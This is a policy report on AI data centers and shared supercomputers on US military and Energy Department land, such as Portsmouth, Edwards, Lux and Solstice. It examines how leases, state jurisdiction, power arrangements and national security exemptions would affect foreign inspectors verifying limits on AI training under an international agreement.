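If the data center stayed inside the base's fence, the base commander would control the road to it. Visitors to an American base generally need a reason to be there and an identity check, and foreign officials usually have to apply in advance through their embassy. The commander can also close the gates during an alert or an exercise. These controls would slow an inspection down, though not make it impossible, and would give the people inside plenty of warning. With a week's notice, an operator could stop a forbidden training run, move its files elsewhere and be using the chips to answer users' questions by the time inspectors arrived.

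Whether moving the fence is feasible depends a lot on where the parcel is. At Edwards it looks fairly easy, because the parcels lie along the inside of the base's perimeter. In Alaska, developers may get their own access points, according to Sweetspot's summary of the Air Force's answers to bidders. DefenseScoop reports that the Army asked bidders for a plan to deal with physical, cyber and supply chain risks, but the Army's entry arrangements at Fort Bliss and Dugway do not appear to be public. If the Army keeps sensitive data at those two bases, it has a reason to leave the fence where it is.

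The developer might also prefer to stay inside the base's fence. Edwards Air Force Base advertises its parcels as having "the security and tax benefits of military-patrolled federal property". A company that chose the base for its patrols would lose some of that benefit if the fence were moved to put the data center outside. So a government that wanted these sites open to inspection could not assume that developers would ask for a separate entrance.

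Even with a separate entrance, the site may also share a power supply with the base. If a developer builds a dedicated power source, the Air Force requires the right of first refusal on its power during a grid outage. The Army's November offer goes further, requiring the developer to be able to restore power to the base within an hour and keep it going for at least 14 days. That would make the power plant part of the base's emergency equipment and give the service an ordinary military reason to restrict access to it.

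The developers at Fort Bliss and Dugway are to build "behind-the-meter" power, according to DefenseScoop's *Army picks companies to build commercial data centers*. The electricity would go straight from the plant to the computers without passing through a public utility's meter, so inspectors could not get the site's power records from a utility. They would have to ask the developer or install their own meters at a plant that the base also relies on.

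### Objections to the leases

Stacie Pettyjohn, who directs the defense program at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Defense One that letting many people onto a base leaves "a lot of room for potential espionage", and possibly sabotage. The Air Force replied that it would take proper precautions to protect its bases.

That reply is thin, but moving the fence would answer much of the objection, because most of the data center's workers would never enter the base. It would not limit what people can see from outside. At Edwards, a technician or an inspector on the roof might get a good view of a test flight. The base could fairly easily keep secret aircraft in their hangars during an inspection that lasted a day or two, but hiding them from technicians who are there every day for 50 years would be harder. Since the Air Force has accepted that risk, it could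 hardly call a short, escorted inspection too dangerous, unless the inspectors worked for a rival government.

Pettyjohn also warned that the government might never get control of the land back. Legally it would, since the leases end and developers must eventually remove what they built, but her concern is reasonable in practice. By the end of a 50-year lease, a site might have its own power plant and thousands of customers, and a base that relied on the plant during blackouts would be reluctant to lose it. The power to revoke a lease early is also less useful if using it means a fight with the developer's lenders.

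Jason Walter, an economist at the University of Tulsa, was more worried about nearby communities. He told DefenseScoop that a data center on federal land might pay little local tax while needing more local infrastructure, and he called rent in kind "concerning" because it could make this worse. However, Section 2667 lets state and local governments tax the tenant's interest in the land, so the sites are not automatically exempt. Walter also thought Fort Bliss seemed short of water. The Army responded that it follows environmental law and considers the effects on the community when it picks parcels. It had already cut the Fort Bliss site to 1,384 acres for cultural and environmental reasons. In the November offer, it told developers to avoid drawing on aquifers and to make their water use neutral or better.

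Local leaders "may be powerless" to stop data centers on military bases, according to the headline of KRPS's *Military data centers are sparking opposition* (2026). The article reports that one of the possible sites near Eielson, in Alaska, includes a military recreation area that local families use. An advocacy group, Veterans for Public Lands, called for a pause on data centers on public land shortly before the Army published its nine-base offer.

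Some of what these critics want would help inspectors, though none of them was thinking about AI agreements. A separate entrance would let inspectors into the data center while keeping strangers off the rest of the base. Cash rent gives local people a clearer idea of what the government is getting, and it doesn't make the military a user of the data center. Congress could require both in the annual defense authorization act, which it regularly uses to amend section 2667. It could also use the act to make every new data center lease allow inspections under any agreement the United States joins. Doing this before the Army signs with Carlyle and CyrusOne would be easier than reopening leases that may run until the 2070s.

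## AI supercomputers shared by the government and technology companies

On leased land, a company's chips are in its own building, and the government is mainly a landlord. Since October 2025, the Energy Department has also announced AI supercomputers that it will share with technology companies inside its national laboratories. There, the laboratory controls who enters, and the company may pay part of the cost, use part of the computing time or perhaps own some of the chips.

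A foreign inspector would probably have more trouble reaching a shared supercomputer than reaching a building with its own entrance at the edge of a military base. But a laboratory that runs a shared supercomputer has its own record of the jobs the technology company runs, which a landlord like SB Energy lacks.

### Lux and Discovery at Oak Ridge

Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, is the only one of the new machines with detailed public terms. The department and the chip designer AMD are jointly investing in it, and the laboratory's supercomputing center, the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, operates it. Lux has just over 4,000 AI chips in about 500 servers. It was running by November 20, 2026, according to *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026).

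The center allocates Lux's time in node-hours (one node for one hour) and has 3.5 million to allocate each year. Half go to the Genesis Mission, a government program to use AI in science, and half are for paying users. From the paying users' half, AMD will take some for development and testing and offer some to public or private partners. The smallest purchase is 175,000 node-hours over six months, enough to run about 40 nodes continuously or 3,200 chips for 18 days.

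How large a model could a company train this way? The center's figures imply about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second per chip in 16-bit arithmetic, the kind behind the usual H100 figure. At 40% efficiency that is 10^15. With eight chips to a node, the commercial half of a year's time comes to

1.75 million node-hours × 8 × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 = about 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is half of a 10^26 FLOP training run. A company that trained in 8-bit arithmetic, as some do, could just about complete the run by buying every commercial hour for a year, leaving none for AMD. So a company is unlikely to exceed a limit of that size using Lux alone. But a developer can start a run on one machine, copy the partly trained weights and continue on another, so inspectors adding up a company's training would need to include what it did on Lux.

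The center should be able to tell them, because Lux uses scheduling software called Slurm, which normally logs who ran each job, on how many nodes and for how long. Lux also uses Kubernetes, a system often chosen for services that run continuously, and its records might be harder to interpret. The logs would not prove whether a job trained a chatbot or a protein model, but a company could hardly use 3,200 chips for 18 days without the center knowing.

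Oak Ridge National Laboratory says Discovery, a larger machine that HPE (Hewlett Packard Enterprise) is building with AMD chips, is due there in 2028. AMD puts the combined private and public investment in Lux and Discovery at $1 billion. The split does not appear to have been disclosed, and neither does any arrangement giving AMD or HPE a share of Discovery's computing time.

### Equinox and Solstice at Argonne

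The planned machines at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, are bigger, and their terms are much vaguer. The Department of Energy announced them in October 2025 in *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*. Equinox would have 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Solstice 100,000, which would make Solstice the largest AI supercomputer in the department's laboratories. The department described a model of shared investment and shared computing power, but the amounts and the shares do not appear to be public. Lockwood, who publishes notes on supercomputers, found it unclear who was paying for Solstice.

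Lockwood was also unsure where Solstice would go, but Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* puts both machines on the laboratory's campus, with Equinox in an existing computing building. Tom's Hardware describes Solstice as a 200 MW system, or about 2 kilowatts per chip. That figure may be out of date, because Nvidia now plans to use its newer Vera Rubin chips, which each need more power.

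Accounts of progress conflict. The department expected Equinox to arrive in 2026, with construction starting immediately. In May 2026 Nvidia described it as "being stood up now" in *Powering the Next American Century*. Argonne's undated page lists both machines as "in the planning stages", and the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Genesis Mission*, also undated, describes them as in early development. Since TechRadar described Lux in late November as the first Genesis supercomputer to go live, Equinox was probably not in regular use by then.

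It is also unclear who owns the chips. Lockwood thinks Oracle is installing Equinox, like Lux, as a "dedicated region", a product in which Oracle puts its own cloud equipment inside a customer's building. If so, Oracle might own chips in a government laboratory, and an inspector wanting to attach a measuring device to them might need permission from both Oracle and the laboratory. Oracle also agreed to give the department's scientists immediate access to other Nvidia chips while they waited. Those chips are presumably in Oracle's commercial data centers, so some government research may be running in buildings that most people wouldn't think of as government sites.

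### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission with Executive Order 14363 on November 24, 2025. The order established the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system, led by the Energy Department, of computers, scientific data and AI models. The platform is to include laboratory supercomputers and "secure cloud-based AI computing environments" (the order, quoted in Lockwood) and be able to train large models.

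The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026), a slide presentation from March, describes the platform's main civilian parts. The American Science Cloud links computers, data stores and laboratory instruments so that researchers can use them through common software. Commercial cloud companies supply some of its computing. The Transformational AI Models Consortium builds models and tools for researchers to share. Teams funded by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) also work on the platform, and NNSA handles the security-related research projects separately. In March, a group from across the department was still working out how to vet users.

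Lockwood argues that the mission began mostly by relabeling existing money, including the $293 million that the department offered to research teams in March. In July, the department launched a $5 billion effort, according to *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026). But for now the platform seems to run largely on supercomputers that the laboratories already had, such as Aurora at Argonne, with Lux as the main addition.

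An inspector would learn very little from knowing that a machine belongs to the Genesis Mission, because it could be a supercomputer that university physicists routinely use, a weapons laboratory's machine or part of a commercial cloud. But national security is one of the mission's stated aims, so an official could cite the mission to justify keeping inspectors away from any of these machines. This would matter under an agreement that exempted sites based on their purpose.

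The platform also makes it easier to split a project across several sites. A team might prepare data at Oak Ridge, train at Argonne and finish in a commercial cloud. Inspectors who checked one site at a time could miss how much computing the project used in total, so they would need job records from every site.

### Open science and classified work

Researchers from universities, laboratories and companies apply for time on the department's open-science machines, such as Aurora and Oak Ridge's Frontier. The laboratories normally publish each project's name and how much time it gets, which would give inspectors a good place to start. The public will probably know less about the paying customers on Lux, who may want to keep their work from competitors.

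Even an open-science machine can hold sensitive data. Lux's security controls allow export-controlled software and data, and Oak Ridge plans stricter controls that would also allow technical data on weapons and other military equipment. Under US export rules, showing such data to a foreign national can count as exporting it. The laboratory would therefore have to keep foreign inspectors away from the files of users who work with such data, but it could still show the inspectors the chips and a list of jobs.

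Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs nuclear weapons for NNSA, is getting supercomputers for both classified and unclassified work. HPE is building Mission and Vision there with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Mission will do only classified work, according to the laboratory, and will replace an existing machine, Crossroads. Vision is for unclassified research. The laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026) gives 2027 and 2028 for their full deployment. Starlight, a small first part of Mission, was due in late 2026. The laboratory is also getting a third machine, Veritas, for its internal research program.

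NNSA (2026) presents the Mission and Vision supercomputers as the kind of partnership the Genesis Mission needs, but the companies share mostly in the design work. Los Alamos and Nvidia worked together for years on the processors. The Energy Department is investing $370 million in the two machines, according to copies of HPE's announcement. Neither HPE nor Nvidia appears to get any of the computing time, so an inspector would be looking at government computers with commercial parts.

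### How Venado became a classified machine

A laboratory can also turn an open machine into a classified one, as Los Alamos did with Venado. The supercomputer opened in April 2024 and spent its first year on unclassified science, such as predicting when materials will fail. In 2025 the laboratory moved it to a classified network, which had been the plan from the start, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025). By late August Venado was running OpenAI's o3 model for national security research, and scientists from the other NNSA laboratories could use it (Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025)).

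Such a move does not require relocating any hardware. Staff generally disconnect the machine from the open network, clear out the old users' data, and connect it to a network that only people with security clearances can use. Going back is harder because anything that has stored secrets, such as a disk drive, stays classified until staff wipe it by an approved method or destroy it.

An inspector who visited in 2024 could in principle have counted Venado's chips and asked the scientists what they were running. A year later the same chips were doing classified work. Los Alamos had announced the change and had an ordinary reason for it, but a government that wanted to cheat could pass an inspection, switch the chips to classified work, and then start a forbidden training run.

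An agreement could deal with part of this by requiring notice before any such move and a final visit for inspectors to record the chips' serial numbers. They would then know roughly how much training the closed machine could do, at least until someone added chips. The same rule would be useful for Vision, which Los Alamos has described as unclassified, because Venado also started as an unclassified machine.

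Running o3 on Venado also puts two sets of secrets on one machine. The government wants to protect the scientists' questions, and OpenAI wants to protect the model's weights. But a limit on training would not by itself restrict inference, so inspectors would mainly need to confirm that nobody was using the same chips to train a new model.

### Which machines are big enough to matter

The table compares the new systems. "Not public" means no figure appears to have been published, and a tilde marks a rough estimate based on 2 kilowatts per chip.

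| System | AI chips | Power | Funding | Division of time | Status, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | 4,000+ | ~8 MW | $1 billion with Discovery, public and private | Half Genesis, half paid use | Running |
| Discovery | Not public | Not public | Included above | Not public | Due 2028 |
| Equinox | 10,000 | ~20 MW | Shared; amounts not public | Shared; split not public | Probably not yet in regular use |
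| Solstice | 100,000 | 200 MW | Shared; amounts not public | Shared; split not public | Planned |
| Mission | Not public | Not public | $370 million with Vision | Classified government work | Full deployment 2027–28 |
| Vision | Not public | Not public | Included above | Unclassified research | Full deployment 2027–28 |

Supercomputer rankings are a poor guide to which of these machines could train a frontier model. Lux came 14th in the November 2026 edition of the Top500 list, which ranks machines by their performance on the very precise 64-bit arithmetic that scientists use in simulations. AI training needs much less precision, and most companies do not enter their AI clusters. Nvidia claims that Solstice will be five times as powerful as the entire Top500 list combined, but the company is apparently comparing low-precision AI operations with the list's 64-bit ones.

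At 40% efficiency in 16-bit arithmetic, a 10^26 FLOP training run would take about nine and a half months on the whole of Lux and about four months on Equinox. On Solstice, it would take about 12 days with Blackwell chips and less with newer chips.

Among the machines with published chip counts, Solstice is therefore the only one that could do a very large run quickly. It would still be small compared with the commercial sites. The company xAI already had about 200,000 AI chips in Memphis by mid-2025. Each of the 17 buildings planned at Portsmouth would have more than twice Solstice's power, and the whole campus would have about 40 times as much.

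If an agreement exempted Lux and Equinox, a cheating government could use them to train one large model, but only slowly and awkwardly. Exempting Solstice would be much more serious, because someone could complete about 30 such training runs there in a year. The split of chips between the government and companies is unpublished, and it also matters most at Solstice, where a company with half the chips could finish one run in just over three weeks.

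### Whose computing is it?

Suppose a drug company buys time on Lux to train a model it plans to sell. The government owns the land, the laboratory controls entry, and AMD has paid for part of the machine. But the drug company chooses what to train and, under the department's usual terms for proprietary work, keeps the results. This is private computing in a government building, and an agreement should count it toward the company's total. If the agreement classified computing by location instead, any developer could escape a limit by renting from a laboratory.

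The laboratory might object that inspectors could not look at the company's jobs without seeing the government's, since both use the same chips, storage and scheduling software. That is a fair reason to withhold the full logs, but the laboratory could still give inspectors the entries for paying customers and the total node-hours used by everyone else. Inspectors could check that the figures added up to what the machine can supply. They would still have to trust the laboratory not to have labeled a company's training run as government research.

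Joint projects are harder to classify, and there will be many. According to Lockwood, research teams applying for the $293 million essentially had to include an industry partner. For example, a laboratory and an AI company could train a model together in the Genesis half of Lux, using government data, and the company could later build it into a commercial product. The logs might show only a government scientist's account.

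Inspectors could ask who gets the model's weights when a training run ends. If the company takes a copy, it gains as much as if it had trained the model in its own data center, so the training run should count as commercial. If the weights stay at the laboratory, the case for calling the training run government computing is much stronger, though the company could still profit by running the model there for its customers.

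## What American law lets inspectors do on federal land

No federal law appears to give anyone a general right to enter an AI data center and check what it is training. For now, inspectors would have to rely on lease terms and on laws that Congress and the states wrote for other purposes.

### The lease terms Biden ordered

Biden's order of January 2025 came closest to building inspection rights into the leases. Its text in the Federal Register told the Defense and Energy departments to require several things of the companies they contracted with, as far as the law and national security allowed. The companies were to:

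- follow government-selected standards for cyber, physical and supply chain security, which would also protect the model weights stored at the site;
- sign a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, so that it could evaluate models at the site for national security and other serious risks;
- report who had invested in the data center and in the models, and limit the role of anyone the departments objected to on security grounds;
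- work with the government on regular assessments of what the models meant for national security.

The evaluation term covered models that a company trained, ran or stored at the site, so training a model elsewhere would not have avoided it. But evaluators mostly want to know what a model can do, such as whether it can help someone break into a bank, and they can often find out over a remote connection without learning how many chips trained the model or where. A memorandum of understanding is also usually a statement of intent that neither side can enforce in court.

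Another weakness of the order was that it placed the duties on "non-Federal parties", defined as companies that contract with the government. At Portsmouth that would have meant SB Energy's affiliate, but the models will belong to OpenAI, which rents from SB Energy. SB Energy could have promised access to the models only if its lease with OpenAI required OpenAI to allow it. Any future inspection clause would therefore have to bind the tenant, and probably the tenant's larger customers, as well as the company that leases the land from the government.

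Trump revoked Biden's order six months later. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) says the reason was that the order would have burdened data centers with "pages of DEI and climate requirements", which is not an objection to evaluating models. The departments do not appear to have leased any land under the order, so revoking it released no company from an existing duty, but it did remove the instruction to put the same terms in every lease.

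The Energy Department seems to have moved away from those terms while Biden's order was still in force. Its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (April 2025) describes some terms a lease might contain. The developer would bear the costs and liabilities, might get credit for in-kind contributions, and would have to follow state and local electricity rules. These terms do not include model evaluations. The department asked companies what purpose a data center would serve, but answering was voluntary.

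Trump's replacement order, also in the Federal Register, does not forbid the old terms, so the departments could restore them. The government can still test OpenAI's models under a voluntary agreement the company signed in 2024 with the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department has since renamed, dropping the word "safety". That agreement depends on OpenAI's cooperation, wherever the company trains its models.

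### What the newer leases contain

The signed Portsmouth lease does not appear to be public, so most of the evidence about current terms comes from solicitations. The Army's solicitations give the agency a right to inspect the property, which Biden's list did not include. Doran, Morton and colleagues (2026) note in *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* that private landlords usually have narrower inspection rights, and that the solicitations also require the developer to obey federal, state and local law and to restore the land at the end.

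Landlords normally use these rights to look for pollution, unsafe wiring or unapproved construction. An Army official on such a visit could count the halls and cooling units, and perhaps the server racks. The wording of the lease would determine whether the official could also read the job records, which might belong to a customer who never signed the lease. Because the right belongs to the Army, a foreign inspector could use it only if the Army agreed to bring one along and the lease allowed guests.

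The government gets further rights if it becomes a customer. Doran and colleagues list these as audit rights, incident reports and rules for handling data. A company that gives the government false information also risks heavy penalties. However, the audits would normally cover only the government's contract. If the Army bought 5% of a data center's computing time, its auditors could check that it got what it paid for, but they would have no obvious right to see the other 95%.

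The Energy Department has no single set of terms. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, its Idaho office and NNSA each issued a solicitation, its environmental cleanup office issued the one for Paducah, and its cleanup and science offices jointly issued the one for Oak Ridge. A standard inspection clause would probably need an instruction from headquarters.

T&D World's *DOE Issues RFP for AI Data Centers and Energy Projects* reports that the department is judging proposals for Oak Ridge on technological readiness, finances, and plans for permits and regulation. According to Sweetspot's summary, tenants there also face foreign ownership restrictions. These restrictions preserve part of Biden's concern about investors, but SoftBank's control of SB Energy did not rule out a lease at Portsmouth.

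The military's requirements are mainly about size, money and security. The Department of the Air Force asked for projects with both 100 MW of new load and $500 million in capital spending, although Trump's order requires only one of these. DefenseScoop reported that the Army asked bidders to propose their own plans for security risks. Under Biden's order, the government would have chosen the standards, which would have made it easier for inspectors to compare sites.

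### Three kinds of federal jurisdiction

States can inspect businesses too, but on federal land their power depends on who has the right to make law there. Ownership does not settle this. The Department of Justice sorts government property into three categories for criminal law, and the same categories largely determine which other state laws apply:

| Federal jurisdiction | Whose law applies | A state AI law passed after the government took jurisdiction |
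|---|---|---|
| Exclusive (a federal enclave) | Federal law, plus older state laws that Congress has left in place | Generally does not apply, unless Congress allows it or the state kept that power |
| Concurrent | Federal and state law | Applies to private tenants |
| Ownership only | State law, much as on private land, plus federal law | Applies to private tenants |

Even where the federal government only owns the land, it keeps constitutional powers and immunities that a private owner lacks, as the California State Lands Commission notes. A state could regulate a commercial tenant on such land, but unless Congress had agreed, it could not, for example, require an Energy Department laboratory next door to get a state license for its supercomputer.

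A state's power over federal land depends heavily on when the government acquired the land. For about a century before 1940, the federal government usually gained some power to make law for land it bought with a state's consent, without having to accept that power formally. Congress then reversed the presumption. Under the current law (OpenJurist, *40 USC 3112*), the government does not have to take exclusive jurisdiction, and an agency that wants any jurisdiction from the state must formally accept it. Otherwise, the law presumes that the state kept its power.

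Large bases and laboratories are often made up of parcels bought in different decades. Suppose the government bought the eastern half of Juniper Flat, the invented site, in 1938, when the state was offering exclusive jurisdiction. It bought the western half in 1951, and no official ever filed an acceptance of jurisdiction. A developer now builds a data center across the old boundary. A new state law requiring data centers to report their chip counts would apply to the western halls but probably not to the eastern ones. A map of federal land wouldn't show this difference, so a lawyer would have to find the deed, the state's consent and any letter of acceptance for each parcel.

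### Portsmouth is probably not an enclave

For Portsmouth, the best evidence comes from a dispute over a workplace accident. In 1980 Esto Miller, a mechanic at the enrichment plant, fell from a scaffold and broke an ankle. He received workers' compensation, and Ohio law allowed an extra award if his employer had broken a state safety rule. The employer, Goodyear Atomic, ran the plant for the Energy Department and argued that Ohio could not apply this law to a federal nuclear facility.

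Miller won in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988) because Congress had clearly allowed states to apply their workers' compensation laws on federal property. In a footnote, the court included Portsmouth among federal facilities "that are not federal enclaves". That is consistent with the site's history, since the government chose it in 1952, after Congress had reversed the presumption. But an agency could have accepted jurisdiction since the ruling, so anyone relying on the footnote should still check the current status of the leased 189 acres. The footnote doesn't cover the legal status of the land at Paducah or Savannah River.

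The court also restated a rule that matters for every kind of hybrid site. A state cannot directly regulate a federally owned facility that performs a federal function, even one run by a private contractor, unless Congress clearly allows it. The court had applied this rule to Paducah in 1976, when it ruled that Kentucky could not require the enrichment plant to get a state air pollution permit.

SB Energy's data center would fail both parts of that test. A private company will own it, and renting computers to OpenAI is not a federal function. Ohio should therefore be able to regulate the building on the leased land much as it regulates the others, as long as its rules do not conflict with federal law. If the government later bought a hall there for classified work, Ohio probably could not regulate that hall but could still regulate the rest.

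Pike County and SB Energy seem to expect Ohio law to apply. Pike County's term sheet would exempt the buildings from property tax, an exemption they would not need if the state could not tax them. It also proposes that the county get at least $100 million a year in sales and use tax, or equivalent payments, once all 17 buildings are working. Most of the campus is on private land, so this is only weak evidence about the federal parcel.

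The tax on computing equipment could help inspectors. If Ohio collects it, the company that buys the chips will have to report what it paid, and a state auditor could ask for the invoices. These records would show roughly how many chips there are and who owns them, which OpenAI and SB Energy have not announced. But tax records are normally confidential, and the company is discussing an exemption with the state.

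### Do state AI laws follow the company or the land?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. All covered companies must normally report serious safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with similar duties but a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

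These duties fall mainly on the company that develops the model. OpenAI is based in San Francisco and has customers in all three states, so it cannot avoid the duties just by training in Ohio. SB Energy owns the building but develops no frontier models, so the laws should not apply to it. The same goes for Carlyle at Fort Bliss and CyrusOne at Dugway.

Building on federal land therefore may not exempt a company from these laws. Suppose an AI company trains a model at Edwards Air Force Base in California, on a parcel that is an enclave. The company could argue that SB 53 does not apply to its work there. But it would write its safety framework at its headquarters and sell the model across the state, so California would have a good case for enforcing the law. The company could much more easily defeat a law that regulated the building itself, such as one requiring it to let state inspectors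 count the chips.

None of the three laws appears to give state officials a right to enter a data center. The Illinois audits come closest, but an auditor can do most of the work of checking whether a company follows its own safety rules through documents and interviews. If the auditor wanted to see how the company protected its model weights on a base, the company would have to arrange for the auditor to be let onto the base.

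Argonne National Laboratory, where the Energy Department plans to put Solstice, is also in Illinois. If an AI company trained a model on part of Solstice, Illinois could require the company to be audited, but it probably could not require the laboratory to admit the auditor, because Argonne is a federal facility with a federal function. The auditor might have to rely on the company's copy of the job records. Congress could also override all three laws, on federal land and everywhere else.

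### Who regulates a private nuclear plant on federal land?

Congress has decided once before that an outside agency should inspect a private tenant on Energy Department land. In the 1990s the department leased parts of the Portsmouth and Paducah plants to USEC, a uranium enrichment company that began as a government corporation. At first the department regulated nuclear safety and security there under an agreement. But a 1992 law required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the independent agency that licenses civilian nuclear plants, to certify USEC's operations. The commission issued the first certificates in November 1996, after which the department could transfer regulation to it.

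When the government sold USEC, the lease transferred to the new private company. A law reproduced in OpenJurist's *42 USC 2297h5* also gave the company the exclusive option to renew. Its successor, Centrus Energy, now runs centrifuges at Portsmouth on property leased from the Energy Department. Centrus operates under a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose inspectors check the company.

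Trump's reactor order of May 2025 takes the opposite approach. Its text in the Federal Register directs the Energy Department itself to approve the design, construction and operation of the private reactors on its sites, and to set aside at least 20 metric tons of a more highly enriched uranium fuel for private projects that it regulates. The department would be the landlord, promoter, fuel supplier and regulator of the same reactor. The order also calls for a reactor on military land that the Army will regulate, to start by September 30, 2028.

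The department has overseen its own reactors for decades, and having one agency do everything is probably faster. But it would be under pressure to overlook a problem that delayed a project it had promised to deliver. AI inspections would create the same pressure. A foreign government would have more reason to believe a report on OpenAI's chips from an agency with no stake in the Ohio campus than from the department that leased land for it.

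The comparison has limits. The commission's inspectors enforce a detailed licensing system under a 1954 law, and the dangers they look for, such as missing uranium, are fairly easy to define. No American agency licenses AI training. If Congress created such an agency, the enrichment plants would be a precedent for giving it authority over private tenants on federal land.

### The critical defense facility designation

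The same reactor order provides for designating some AI data centers connected with the Energy Department as "critical defense facilities". The term comes from a 2015 electricity law, section 824o-1 of title 16 of the US Code, which is about keeping the power on, not restricting entry.

Under that law, the Energy Secretary designates sites that are critical to the country's defense and vulnerable to losing electricity from an outside supplier. If the president declares a grid security emergency, such as a major cyberattack on power companies, the secretary can order the companies to protect or restore electricity to those sites. The orders last up to 15 days at a time.

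Portsmouth would initially meet the electricity test, because its first 800 MW will come mainly over the existing grid. It is less clear that a data center answering commercial customers' questions is critical to defense. The order lets the department designate part of a data center rather than all of it, so the department could choose a hall used for national security work. It could not designate anything at the Air Force's Alaska sites, because the law covers only the 48 contiguous states and the District of Columbia.

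The power plants at Portsmouth could also count as "defense critical electric infrastructure," which the law defines as equipment that serves a designated site but has a different owner and operator than the site. The gas plants would fit this definition because SB Energy does not expect to own or operate them. A plant belonging to the data center's operator would not fit, even though the order asks agencies to give all the necessary power equipment this status where the law allows.

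The law's secrecy rules are a bigger problem for inspectors than the designation. The Energy Department or the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate electricity sales, can mark sensitive information about critical power equipment as protected, which bars agencies from releasing it under public records laws. The protected information could include substation maps and some of the power data that would help inspectors estimate how many chips were running.

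These rules do not make the information classified or stop a company from showing visitors its own meters. The law requires officials to develop ways of sharing protected information with Canadian and Mexican authorities, whose grids connect to the American one. An AI agreement could include a similar arrangement, though sharing grid data with China would be much more controversial.

No AI data center appears to have this designation publicly, but one could have it secretly, because the department does not seem to publish a list of critical defense facilities. The law does not set rules on who may enter a designated site. To refuse inspectors, the department would have to rely on something else, such as its power to control entry to its property, where trespassing can be a crime. The designation would still help the department politically, because officials could point to their own earlier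 finding that the site was critical to defense.

### American officials and foreign inspectors

American inspectors already work at sensitive federal sites. A consent decree on hazardous waste at the Portsmouth plant, published by the Ohio Attorney General, allows Ohio's environmental agency and its contractors to monitor, observe and test. Forster reported that the same agency is handling SB Energy's application to fill streams and wetlands on the private land. But these inspectors' legal duties don't involve AI, so a wetlands inspector, for example, cannot ask to see training records.

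By default, a foreign inspector would have no legal right to enter. The president could invite one as a courtesy, but a later president could withdraw the invitation. A lasting right would require an international agreement specifying what inspectors may see, how much notice they must give and what the government may hide.

Congress would probably have to pass a law as well. American courts do not automatically enforce every treaty, and the Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. If OpenAI refused entry, the government would need a way to make it let inspectors in, such as a warrant. A lease could avoid much of such a dispute by requiring the developer to consent to inspections in advance and to get the same consent from its tenants. The new law would also have to cover the inspectors' visas and the export rules on showing them technical data.

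The inspector would then need permission from whoever controls the site. On the private land in Ohio, SB Energy could give it. On the leased 189 acres, the Energy Department might also have to approve, depending on where it puts its fence and what the lease says about visitors. At Edwards, the Air Force has offered to move the fence where feasible, which could make base permission unnecessary. But the base was answering a question about construction workers and data center staff, not foreign officials.

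## What triggers a national security exemption

If the United States joined an agreement that gave foreign inspectors a right to enter AI data centers, a national security exemption would be the government's main legal way to keep them out of a particular site. Governments have worded these exemptions very differently, and the wording would determine how much of a hybrid site stayed closed.

### Four possible triggers

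An exemption can depend on the place, the owner or user, the purpose of the activity, or the information that an inspection would reveal. These criteria usually lead to the same result at a missile base, but they often conflict at a hybrid site, such as a commercial data center on military land.

Suppose an AI company and a nuclear weapons laboratory use chips owned by an investment fund, in separate halls at Juniper Flat, an invented site on Energy Department land. The laboratory runs classified simulations for eight months of the year and unclassified climate models for the other four.

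| Trigger | What the agreement exempts | What stays closed at Juniper Flat |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Energy Department land | The whole building, all year |
| User | Weapons laboratories | The laboratory's hall, all year |
| Purpose | Nuclear weapons work | The laboratory's hall, for eight months |
| Information | Nuclear weapons secrets | Certain screens, disks and job records, but neither hall |

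If the exemption depended on who owned the computers, it would cover nothing, because the fund is private.

Inspectors can check a rule based on location with a map, but a government can shield anything from inspection by putting it on exempt land. A rule based on purpose matches what is actually secret more closely, but inspectors come to find out what the chips are doing, and they would have to rely on the government's account of that before learning whether they could look. A rule that protects only specific information leaves the most open to inspection, but it leads to long arguments about what to conceal.

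In practice, governments combine these triggers. The two main agreements on nuclear inspections in the United States define the exemption by an activity's purpose, and the exemption ends up covering many places.

### The voluntary offer agreement

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is linked to the United Nations, inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. It calls these checks "safeguards". The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear work. It recognizes five nuclear-weapon states, including the United States, and does not require them to accept any.

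Countries such as West Germany and Japan feared that inspections would cost their nuclear industries money and expose trade secrets, while their American competitors would face no inspections. President Johnson therefore offered in 1967 to accept safeguards on American civilian sites too. The offer was critical in winning those countries over, according to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004). The United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency signed the resulting agreement, INFCIRC/288, in 1977, and it took effect in 1980.

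The agreement lets the IAEA apply safeguards to nuclear material in all American facilities except those "associated with activities with direct national security significance", according to a copy published by the Federation of American Scientists. The purpose of an activity therefore triggers the exemption, but the exemption covers the whole facility associated with it. Part I of the agreement, which sets out the main obligations, does not define "direct" or "associated".

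The United States makes that judgment by drawing up a list of eligible facilities, and the IAEA chooses which of them to inspect. The government can add or remove facilities as it "deems appropriate". It must normally give notice before removing a facility that the IAEA is already inspecting, but it can skip the notice in exceptional circumstances.

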